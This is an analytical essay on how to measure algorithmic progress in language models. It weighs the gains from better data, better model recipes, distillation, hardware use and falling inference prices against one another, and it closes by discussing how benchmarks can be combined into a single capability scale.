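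However, training time also falls when programmers make better use of the same chips, which doesn't reduce the number of FLOPs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to break down a similar figure, a roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. It attributes only about 5-fold to better learning algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware, code better suited to that hardware, and better data. These are rough guesses by a writer who says he has no experience of training language models. Counting the FLOPs in the fast modern runs would test Gundlach and colleagues' position better than any further extrapolation from LSTMs.

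Gundlach and colleagues also did not run experiments on training data or on post-training, the stage after pretraining when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. Epoch AI similarly suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. But nobody has measured how the gain from these methods changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining.

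A method that helps at small scale can also stop helping, or do harm, at larger scale. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering out poor training data helps small runs but becomes harmful with enough compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If so, small experiments can overstate the value of a new method as well as understate it.

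Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This observation fits Gundlach and colleagues' account least well, because capabilities should have improved much less if most progress came from using more compute with the same few methods. It doesn't refute their results, which concern pretraining loss up to 2023, whereas recent gains owe a lot to post-training. But it does mean some other source of efficiency has become important, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

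## Whether the gains come from algorithms or from data

Most published estimates count any improvement that extra compute does not explain as "algorithmic progress". That is a poor name for the recent progress if better data explains much of it.

Economists measure technology in a similar way. Suppose a country's output grows by 4% in a year, and extra workers and machines account for 3 points of that. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity, which people often read as technological progress. But it includes everything that the extra workers and machines don't account for, such as better schooling, better management and errors in the statistics. When economists began to count schooling as an input, they found that better-educated workers accounted for part of the growth that had been credited to technology.

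Data quality may be a similar hidden input in AI. The regressions for language models include the number of tokens a model trained on but not how useful those tokens were, so the gain from replacing spam with textbooks looks like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI now prefers the term "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data.

The regressions cannot show how much of the gain comes from algorithms and how much from data. Ho and colleagues attributed nearly all the progress to the data term in their regression, but that term rises both when the text improves and when a better method lets a model learn more from the same text.

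### Millidge's case for data

Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, argues that a large part of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Millidge relies mostly on experience in the field and admits presenting no detailed evidence. According to Millidge, few recent algorithmic changes had a large effect. The main one was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which worked partly because better data had made models good enough to solve some of the problems when that training began.

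Data, meanwhile, changed a great deal. Developers once cleaned web text with hand-written rules, but many now use a classifier, a small program that learns to recognise useful text. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one. To choose its training examples, they mixed candidate text into the last training steps of a nearly finished language model and kept the kinds of text that improved the model's performance. These included textbooks, instructions with answers, and educational text written by other language models. They trained the classifier on this text and used it to select about a trillion tokens of English from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

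Developers also use synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, and they pay experts to write problems with worked answers. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge's main example compares two language models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their designs are almost identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. The comparison is some evidence for this, but Qwen3's dataset was also much bigger. Training a model of the same size on more text takes more compute, so some of the improvement comes from the extra compute.

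Millidge calls data "high-quality" when it is close to the tasks that people care about and test. He compares the rise in models' scores to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and the models to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests models on those posts.

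This account is hard to check against released models because better data and more compute usually arrived together. Nobody released a model with GPT-4's compute and GPT-3's data, for example. Millidge therefore proposed training both old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute, and expected most of the gain to come from the data.

### Crossing seven recipes with seven corpora

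Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe (the network design, optimiser and training settings) and one public corpus of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Wang and colleagues' Ultra-FineWeb.

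Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOPs. At each budget, they tried several model sizes and picked the best split of compute between model size and data. All the models used the same tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han also tuned the learning rate, but they warn that limited tuning makes the figures for recipes more uncertain than their error bars suggest.

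They compared the models using OLMES, a standard way of running ten fairly easy tests that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss on the models' training corpora, because some text is harder to predict than other text. To calculate a gain, they took the score the older recipe or corpus reached with a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one matched it.

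| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (± one standard deviation) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Better model recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |

The first two totals are Patel and Han's figures at 10^19 FLOPs, and the third compounds their joint annual rate over six years. Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times as much gain from data as from models. Because the gains multiply, counting doublings is more informative. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings and models about 1.9, so data accounted for roughly two-thirds of the doublings.

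This supports Millidge, but the experiment leaves out the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. Every recipe uses a Transformer, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. Patel and Han also gave the oldest recipe the best division of compute between model size and data, which developers did not know in 2019. Using that division makes almost no difference at 10^19 FLOPs but a large one in bigger runs. The remaining changes are mostly small improvements of the kind for which Gundlach and colleagues had found a combined gain of less than 10-fold, so a 3.7-fold gain fits their results well.

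### Why the joint gain is smaller than the product

If the gains from data and models were independent, using both should give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. The joint rate of 1.57 a year gives only about 15-fold, and the top of its range gives 20-fold. Yet Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent. When they compared all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores.

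The two findings can both be right, because one concerns points and the other concerns compute. Take an invented baseline that scores 30 with 10^17 FLOPs, 36 with 10^18 and 40 with 10^19. Suppose that better data adds 4 points at every budget and a better model adds 2. The compute needed to score 40 is then as follows:

- With better data, a developer needs the budget at which the baseline scores 36. That is 10^18 FLOPs, a 10-fold gain.
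- With a better model, the developer needs the budget at which the baseline scores 38, about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOPs. The gain is 3.2-fold.
- With both, the developer needs the budget at which the baseline scores 34, about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOPs. The gain is 22-fold.

The points add exactly, but the joint gain is 22-fold rather than 32-fold because the baseline's score rises faster at small compute budgets than at large ones. The gains would multiply exactly only if each tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points.

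The shortfall in the real experiment is much larger. Once a developer has the better data, the better recipe adds only a factor of about 1.25. A bend in the curve could explain the whole shortfall only if it were very sharp. Newer recipes may also help less at small budgets, and some of the shortfall may be noise, since Patel and Han trained only one model for each of the 49 combinations.

This makes dividing the credit somewhat arbitrary. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, improving the data first gives a 12-fold gain from data and then a 1.25-fold gain from the recipe. Improving the recipe first gives 3.7-fold from the recipe and then about 4-fold from data. Counted in doublings, data's share of the joint gain is about 90% in the first case and about half in the second.

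### Why the Pile scored badly

The Pile, one of the newer corpora, did much worse than its predecessor, OpenWebText. Patel and Han found that models trained on the Pile needed more compute to reach the same OLMES score, although they had to extrapolate to get the exact figure. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (*The Pile*, 2021) had combined 22 sources into 825 gibibytes of English text because they expected variety to give models broader knowledge.

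The likely reason is that the corpus doesn't match the test. About 40% of the Pile, by weight, is biomedical and other scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, which probably do little to help a small model answer everyday multiple-choice questions. *OLMES* (2024) leaves for future work any task in which a model writes its own answer, so a model gets no credit there for being able to write a program.

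Gao and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile and on two corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The model trained on the Pile was better than the others at predicting text from all 22 of the Pile's sources. This test favours the Pile because the test text came from the same sources, and Gao and colleagues did not compare the Pile with OpenWebText. But someone who wanted a model for legal or medical text would have good reason to call the Pile progress.

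The choice of test also affects how much the newest corpus appears to help. Wang and colleagues selected data by how much it improved a model's performance, and they used random text from the Pile and several other corpora as examples for their classifier to reject. Some of the 12-fold gain therefore probably reflects a closer match between the training text and tests of this kind. Comparisons between model recipes also depend on the test. GPT-NeoX, one of the newer recipes, did worse than GPT-2 on OLMES at 10^19 FLOPs but better at predicting educational web text.

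### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Some apparent gains in efficiency come from another model's training. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all the possible next words, rather than only from the word that appeared in the text, as in ordinary training. After "the beginning of a beautiful", for instance, the teacher may give both "day" and "life" high probabilities, which is more informative than one correct answer. Distillation can also mean training a model on text that a larger model has written.

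The student can then reach a given score with little compute of its own. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, break the full cost into three parts:

total compute = training the student + running the teacher on the student's text + training the teacher

Training a student model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. If the teacher has 7 billion parameters, running it on the same text takes another 1.4 × 10^21. Training the teacher on 140 billion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^21. The total is 13 times the student's own training compute, but a database of models would typically list only the student's.

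A well-known example is DistilBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. It kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*). Epoch AI cites an article that puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's.

That figure seems to compare DistilBERT with the wrong model. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 GPUs for about 90 hours, or about 720 GPU-hours. For comparison, they mention that RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that needed much more compute, took 1,024 GPUs for a day, or 24,576 GPU-hours. DistilBERT's total is about 3% of RoBERTa's.

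*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training BERT's base version took 6.4 × 10^19 FLOPs and that the shorter of two RoBERTa runs took ten times as many. If the shorter run took a day, and the GPUs did a similar amount of work per hour, DistilBERT used about 30% as much compute as BERT.

Adding the teacher's compute eliminates even that saving, bringing the total to about 1.3 times BERT's. Sanh and colleagues also started DistilBERT from a copy of every second layer of BERT. When they started from random values instead, its average score fell by 3.7 points. Clark and colleagues sensibly count the teacher's compute, listing two other distilled versions of BERT at BERT's compute "plus" an unstated amount.

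Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on what a study is measuring. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can beat ordinary training, up to some compute budget, if a teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer must train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total compute. A company that distils an existing model saves money, so leaving out the teacher's compute is reasonable in a study of how cheaply followers can catch up, but misleading in a study of how good algorithms have become. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with the same maximum training budget.

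Distillation cannot explain the whole trend, however. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

### Whether the split holds for larger models

Patel and Han doubt that their result applies to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large one can learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of poor text. Strict filtering also shrinks the corpus, so a large training run may have to repeat the same text many times. Wang and colleagues report an example in which a filtered version of FineWeb did better than plain FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, after 8 billion tokens, but worse on that test and several others after 380 billion.

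Training at larger scale could also favour newer corpora, which are much larger. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion, so its small size mattered little in the experiment. At 10^20 FLOPs, a developer would have to train on all of it about twice, and far more often at the scale of today's largest models. The experiment therefore probably overstates the value of filtering and understates the value of collecting more text.

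Patel and Han also argue that compute efficiency is the wrong measure of much model research. Large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and many changes to model design are meant to prevent these problems. Such a change may save no compute at 10^19 FLOPs and still make a run of 10^25 FLOPs possible. This is a good reason not to conclude that model research mattered less than data, though it does not show how much model research mattered.

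*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes more of the gains to algorithms. It analyses a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The training data stays the same, so better data cannot explain the gains. The contest began in 2024 from a copy of GPT-2, and the essay treats its records as a proxy for progress since 2019. It estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year, or roughly 30-fold in total. Some of this gain may not carry over to other models, because contestants tune their methods to a single target.

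The table below compares this with other rough estimates of progress since GPT-2.

| Estimate | Better data | Better models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 12-fold | 3.7-fold | Multiple-choice tests |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 8-fold (guess) | 5-fold (guess) | Reasoning and knowledge tests |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | About 10-fold | About 30-fold | HellaSwag for data, loss for models |

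The 10-fold figure for data in the last row includes gains from using data better, such as by not repeating the same text many times. The essay's guess is that better text alone gave only a 2-fold to 4-fold gain. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites reported gains of 6-fold to 9-fold from filtering, curation and synthetic data.

In most of these estimates, better data saved a substantial amount of compute, but its share of the gains varies. Part of the variation comes from whether a study measures benchmark scores or loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* expects better data to improve benchmark scores but probably not loss. The essay on the contest also finds Millidge's view more plausible for specialised benchmarks, such as tests of advanced mathematics. Better data may therefore account for most of the remainder in a study of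 benchmark scores, even if it does not in a study of loss.

### What this means for a general rate

The source of a gain affects how widely it is likely to apply. A better optimiser can reduce the compute needed to train on almost any text, whereas a million worked algebra problems mainly help with mathematics. Some changes to data are more general, though, and removing spam from a corpus probably helps with many tasks. The more closely developers match their data to particular tasks, the less one can infer from a gain on those tasks about performance on others.

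The gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can differ greatly between technical subjects. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Measured by the pretraining compute needed to match a score, the gain was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smallest distilled model scored 84% on MATH and 34% on GPQA, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% and 72%. Across broader sets of tests, Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold gain.

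Progress from data could still become broad if developers repeat the work for one subject after another. The rate in each subject would then depend on how much they spend on it, and a rate measured in mathematics or programming, where they have spent heavily, would overstate progress in neglected subjects. Filtering can also improve a fixed collection only so much, and most of the corpora that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. Further gains from data would have to come from new human work or synthetic data, and Patel and Han did not test how well either can extend a corpus.

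## Whether savings in operations are savings in money and time

Studies of algorithmic progress mostly count savings in floating-point operations (FLOPs). But developers pay for chips by the hour, and halving the operations doesn't always halve the bill. Hernandez and Brown accepted that institutions eventually care about dollars, but counted FLOPs to isolate the effect of algorithms, and because arithmetic limited their own experiments more often than memory or communication between chips did.

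For a developer that rents chips, the cost of a training run is

cost = F × p / (u × S)

where F is the number of FLOPs, p is the price of one chip for an hour, S is the most FLOPs the chip can do in an hour, and u is utilisation, the share of that maximum the chip achieves in practice. A run of 10^21 FLOPs on Nvidia's H100 chips, at $3.44 an hour and 40% utilisation, costs about $2,400. At 20% utilisation it costs twice as much, with the same algorithm and the same FLOPs. Using more chips shortens the run but doesn't make it cheaper.

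A new method therefore saves money in proportion to the FLOPs it saves only if the other three terms stay the same.

### Memory, precision and idle chips

Chips often sit idle waiting for data. An H100 can do about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each number it fetches many times. Training does this well because a model learns from all the tokens of a text in parallel, as an article in ACM Queue explains.

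Generating text uses chips much less efficiently, since the model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch every parameter the model uses, and it does only about one operation per byte. According to imec's *What is your GPU*, processing many users' requests together partly remedies this, because each parameter fetched then serves all of them. The chip must still fetch each user's stored context separately.

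FlashAttention, a way of computing the attention step in a Transformer, saves time by moving less data to and from main memory. The attention step scores how relevant each token is to every other, which makes a table of about 4 million scores for a text of 2,048 tokens. Ordinary code writes this table to main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, and never stores the whole table. It does slightly more arithmetic than ordinary code because it recalculates some scores instead of storing them.

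FlashAttention made some training runs about three times as fast, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but a study that counts only FLOPs would find no gain from it. Other runs gained less, because the saving depends on how much of the run's time goes to attention. If attention takes 30% of the time, making it three times as fast shortens the whole run by only 20%. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) counts FlashAttention among the advances that help even developers with very little compute.

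The cost of a FLOP also depends on number precision. An operation on 8-bit numbers and one on 32-bit numbers each count as one FLOP, but the 8-bit operation needs less circuitry and a quarter of the data. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips at 16-bit precision has grown by 36% a year, and that specialised circuits and number formats have added further gains.

Software can change the cost of running a model very quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that a DeepSeek model's output per chip rose 110-fold in 26 days on unchanged hardware. A gain that large mostly shows how badly the first version of the software used the chip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

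### DAWNBench

DAWNBench, a contest to train neural networks quickly and cheaply, gave an early sign of how far cost and FLOPs can diverge. One task was to reach about the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. According to Hernandez and Brown, the original benchmark run cost $2,323, and less than a year after the contest was announced, an entrant reached the target accuracy for $12.60, a 184-fold saving. In their own comparison at the same accuracy, FLOPs fell only 10-fold.

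Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of about 18. Hernandez and Brown attribute the difference to better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation, but they did not measure how much each contributed. A year of Moore's law gives a factor of only about 1.4. Chips designed for neural networks may have given more, but much of the saving probably came from cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation.

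The factor of 18 is rough because the 10-fold figure covers four years of published classifiers, whereas the contestants used their own models over a much shorter period. If they cut FLOPs by less than 10-fold, the other causes contributed more than 18-fold.

### FLOPs and minutes in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public training contest that began in 2024, allows a closer comparison because contestants publish their code and all use the same hardware. They compete to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text in the least time, using eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

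In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach asked two AI coding tools to estimate how many FLOPs each record-setting run had used. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer FLOPs, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. On this evidence, FLOPs are a good stand-in for time. FLOPs tracked time less closely in a second track of the contest, which uses a 350-million-parameter model.

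The factor of 1.1 is surprisingly small given what some contestants did. METR reports a 30% speed-up from switching to FlexAttention, a software tool for computing attention efficiently, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions a 9% speed-up from installing a newer version of PyTorch. Other records came from merging steps of a calculation or improving how the code reads memory, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 8-bit arithmetic in part of the network. Some of FlexAttention's benefit may count as saved FLOPs, since it makes skipping distant tokens easy. If that doesn't explain the small factor, some records must have saved operations while using the chips less well, or the estimated FLOPs are wrong.

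METR also classified the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Most of the first 20 records caught up with existing research. METR rated most of the improvements as shallow or moderate, and these produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Using only the contest's own dates would give a rate of about 6.5 times a year, but much of that would come from adopting older ideas. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives the rate of 1.6 times a year.

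That rate is still higher than the laboratory experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* would predict. The speedrun's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the improvements tested in the experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that the experiments left out some innovations, but the contestants' tuning may also explain part of the gap. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of their tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. However, tests at 1.5 billion parameters showed similar but slightly smaller gains.

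The hardware is the bigger limitation for the question of cost. Eight chips in one machine can exchange data quickly, while a large training run may use tens of thousands of chips and lose much of their utilisation to communication. The contest therefore leaves out one of the main engineering problems of large-scale training. It also uses only one dataset, and its starting code already included FlashAttention and other speed improvements, so there was little left to gain from those techniques.

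To estimate the earlier gains, Gundlach compared two training runs of GPT-2's largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The original run cost about $50,000 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced the model's performance in 2024 for $672. Gundlach estimates that hardware gave 11 times as many FLOPs per dollar by then, and that Karpathy needed about a third as many FLOPs. The remaining factor is

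50,000 / (11 × 3 × 672) ≈ 2.25

This is the estimated gain from everything that makes better use of the hardware. Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, mainly because OpenAI never published how long it trained GPT-2.

The hardware figure also appears to mix precisions. It is based on an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, which Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* lists as the chip's speed for 8-bit numbers. The older Google chip in the comparison worked with 16-bit numbers, at which the H100 is half as fast. Using 16-bit speeds for both chips makes the hardware gain about 5.5-fold and the remaining factor about 4.5, which is no longer minor but is still well below the 18-fold gap in DAWNBench.

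### Did system optimisations give 20-fold or 2-fold?

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, tried to sort all the progress in language models into categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Some of his categories save FLOPs, some save only money or time, and others are hard to express as savings at all:

- **Learning algorithms.** Apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to the scaling rule, Byrnes guesses that these have given less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
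- **Longer contexts.** Some changes to attention greatly reduce the memory needed for long texts. Byrnes thinks they matter a lot but could not find a way to put a number on them.
- **Optimisations.** These fit a training run to particular hardware, through lower precision, better division of work between chips, and methods such as FlashAttention.
- **Data.** This includes expert-written text, synthetic text and distillation.
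- **New kinds of training and use.** Examples are learning from human feedback, reasoning at length before answering, and handling images.

In the first version of the essay, Byrnes put the gain from optimisations at up to 20-fold. A reader replied in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* that it was closer to 2-fold, because the utilisation of large training runs had barely changed:

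| Training run | Year | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (one chip) | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and there is no clear upward trend. The reader argued that most engineering work at this scale only offsets the growing communication overhead as developers add chips.

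Byrnes accepted the data and rewrote the section. He now argues that the two numbers measure different things. With the hardware and model fixed, optimisation might give a 20-fold gain over a hasty first implementation, or perhaps 3-fold over one that engineers have already worked on for some months. Across the largest runs of successive years, however, utilisation stays about the same, because each new generation of chips and each larger cluster creates new inefficiencies for engineers to remove. The gains cannot continue indefinitely in either case, since utilisation cannot exceed 100% and numbers need at least one bit.

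Distinguishing savings in operations from savings in money and time resolves most of the dispute, and probably also explains a disagreement over GPT-2. METR cites two estimates of total progress since 2019. Whitfill estimates that training time on fixed hardware fell by a factor of 707, while Gundlach estimates that cost fell by a factor of about 75. Both find that FLOP efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 over seven years. Dividing total progress by that gain leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for better use of the hardware on Whitfill's estimate, and only about 2 to 3 on Gundlach's.

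Whitfill's total includes FlashAttention and the move to 16-bit numbers. Modern chips have fast circuits for 16-bit arithmetic that older 32-bit code would leave idle, so the switch counts as a software gain when the hardware is held fixed. Gundlach compares each run on the hardware of its own time and attributes most of that gain to better chips. Both choices are reasonable, but multiplying Whitfill's 707-fold gain by the growth in chip performance would count part of the progress twice.

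Byrnes describes a similar mistake with utilisation. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then raise it back to 60%. They have made training 1.5 times as fast. But the company's total FLOPs already include that improvement, so effective compute should not include it again as an algorithmic gain. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates Amodei's guess of 4 times a year.

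As a check, Byrnes applied his categories to the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell roughly 600-fold, from about $43,000 for the original to about $73 for Karpathy's small model nanochat. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to optimisations, and guesses that learning algorithms contributed a factor of 5 and data a factor of 8.

FLOPs are a fair guide to the cost of well-engineered training runs, after adjustment for hardware prices. The evidence comes from large laboratories and expert contestants, and less skilled developers could easily save more by fixing their code than by adopting a better algorithm.

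### The price of running a model

Most users never train a model, so they care about the price of running one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the lowest available prices per token between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the price of running the whole test. The number of tokens matters because reasoning models can have a low price per token but write far more tokens. The three benchmarks were the science test GPQA-Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems.

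A regression then estimated how quickly the price fell among models with the same score. For the best-value models it fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified and 12-fold on the mathematics test, though the software estimate rests on only 13 data points and its interval includes no fall at all. To find the part due to algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues made several adjustments:

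| Models included | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Mathematics (mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Best-value open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 0.85 | 1.9 |

Each number is the factor by which the price fell per year. The headline estimate, a factor of about 3 per year, comes from the third row.

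Restricting the data to best-value models has the largest effect on the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. They reason that sensible users would not choose such a model, and that its developer may have had another goal, such as speed. But the rule can remove expensive new models and never expensive early ones, so it makes prices appear to fall faster. Without it, the estimate for science drops to a factor of 0.85 a year, which would mean that algorithms became slightly less efficient, but the interval of 0.4 to 1.7 is too wide to support that conclusion. The estimate of 3 times a year therefore applies only to best-value models, much as Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain applies only to record-setting classifiers.

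The restriction to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is meant to remove the effect of changing profit margins on prices. Many companies can offer the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. This is sensible, but it assumes that open and closed models improve at the same technical rate. On the mathematics test, prices fell 2.5 times as fast when closed models were included. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the difference as increasing competition, but it could also mean that closed developers had better algorithms.

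The hardware adjustment contains a small error. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied by 0.7, as if hardware costs fell by 30% a year, but their source, Epoch AI, reports that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5 for science and 3.6 for mathematics. The 30% is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that, measured by bits processed, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, a gain of nearly 50% a year. Using that rate would bring the results back to about 3.

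Epoch AI based the 30% figure on the purchase price of new servers, but companies that run models often rent chips, and rental prices can move in the opposite direction. H100 rental prices rose 35% between January and October 2026, and those for the newer H200 rose 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These increases came after the study's data end, so they do not affect its result. But applying the same adjustment to 2026 prices would probably underestimate the gain from software.

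The factor that remains after the adjustments isn't a measure of FLOPs, because a company can also lower its price by using its chips better. Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a fall in the operations needed for a task. SemiAnalysis attributes most gains in inference performance to better use of chips. Utilisation is low when models generate text, which leaves more room for such gains than in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still gives the science estimate half the weight in its combined rate of efficiency progress.

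Byrnes instead attributes falling prices mainly to developers distilling ever-better large models into small ones. A commenter objected that distillation should give only a single jump, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a better teacher model allows a smaller student model. A developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score by distilling an older model, but only 40 billion by distilling a newer one. The price of that score would then keep falling as long as the largest models kept improving, even if the method of distillation never changed. This seems right, but it means the fall in prices depends partly on growing spending on teacher models.

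How fast prices fell also depended heavily on the models' scores. Before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest.

People who always use the best model have not saved money. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Among the best-value models, about half of the improvement over time on the science test disappeared once they controlled for price. Controlling for price made no difference among the seven models that set new records on that test, but seven models are too few to establish how much of the progress at the frontier users could have had without paying more.

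## Whether gains on one benchmark carry over to others

In the price study by Gundlach and colleagues, prices fell more than twice as fast on a mathematics test as on a science test. Savings in training compute also differ between tests, so estimating a general rate of progress from one benchmark is risky.

Each benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 was clearly better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning they become too easy to separate the best models.

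Developers also train their models to do well on well-known tests, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. In Epoch AI's survey, this makes Ho only slightly more sceptical of fast rates of progress, because models do generalise to some extent.

Scores on one test can fail to predict scores on another, even when both measure the same skill. Models' scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified predicted their results on a separate set of software tasks less accurately than guessing the average result would have.

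### One scale for 38 benchmarks

The main remedy is to combine many benchmarks into one score. A plain average would be unfair, because few models have taken every test and a model that took only easy ones would look too good. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind instead estimated the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Their equation is

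score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

This can connect models that have no test in common, as an invented example shows. Suppose that every slope is 1. An old model scores 27% on an easy test and a middling model scores 73%, which puts them one unit below and one unit above the test's difficulty. The middling model then scores 27% on a harder test, so the harder test must be two units more difficult than the easy one. If a new model scores 73% on the harder test, it is four units above the old model.

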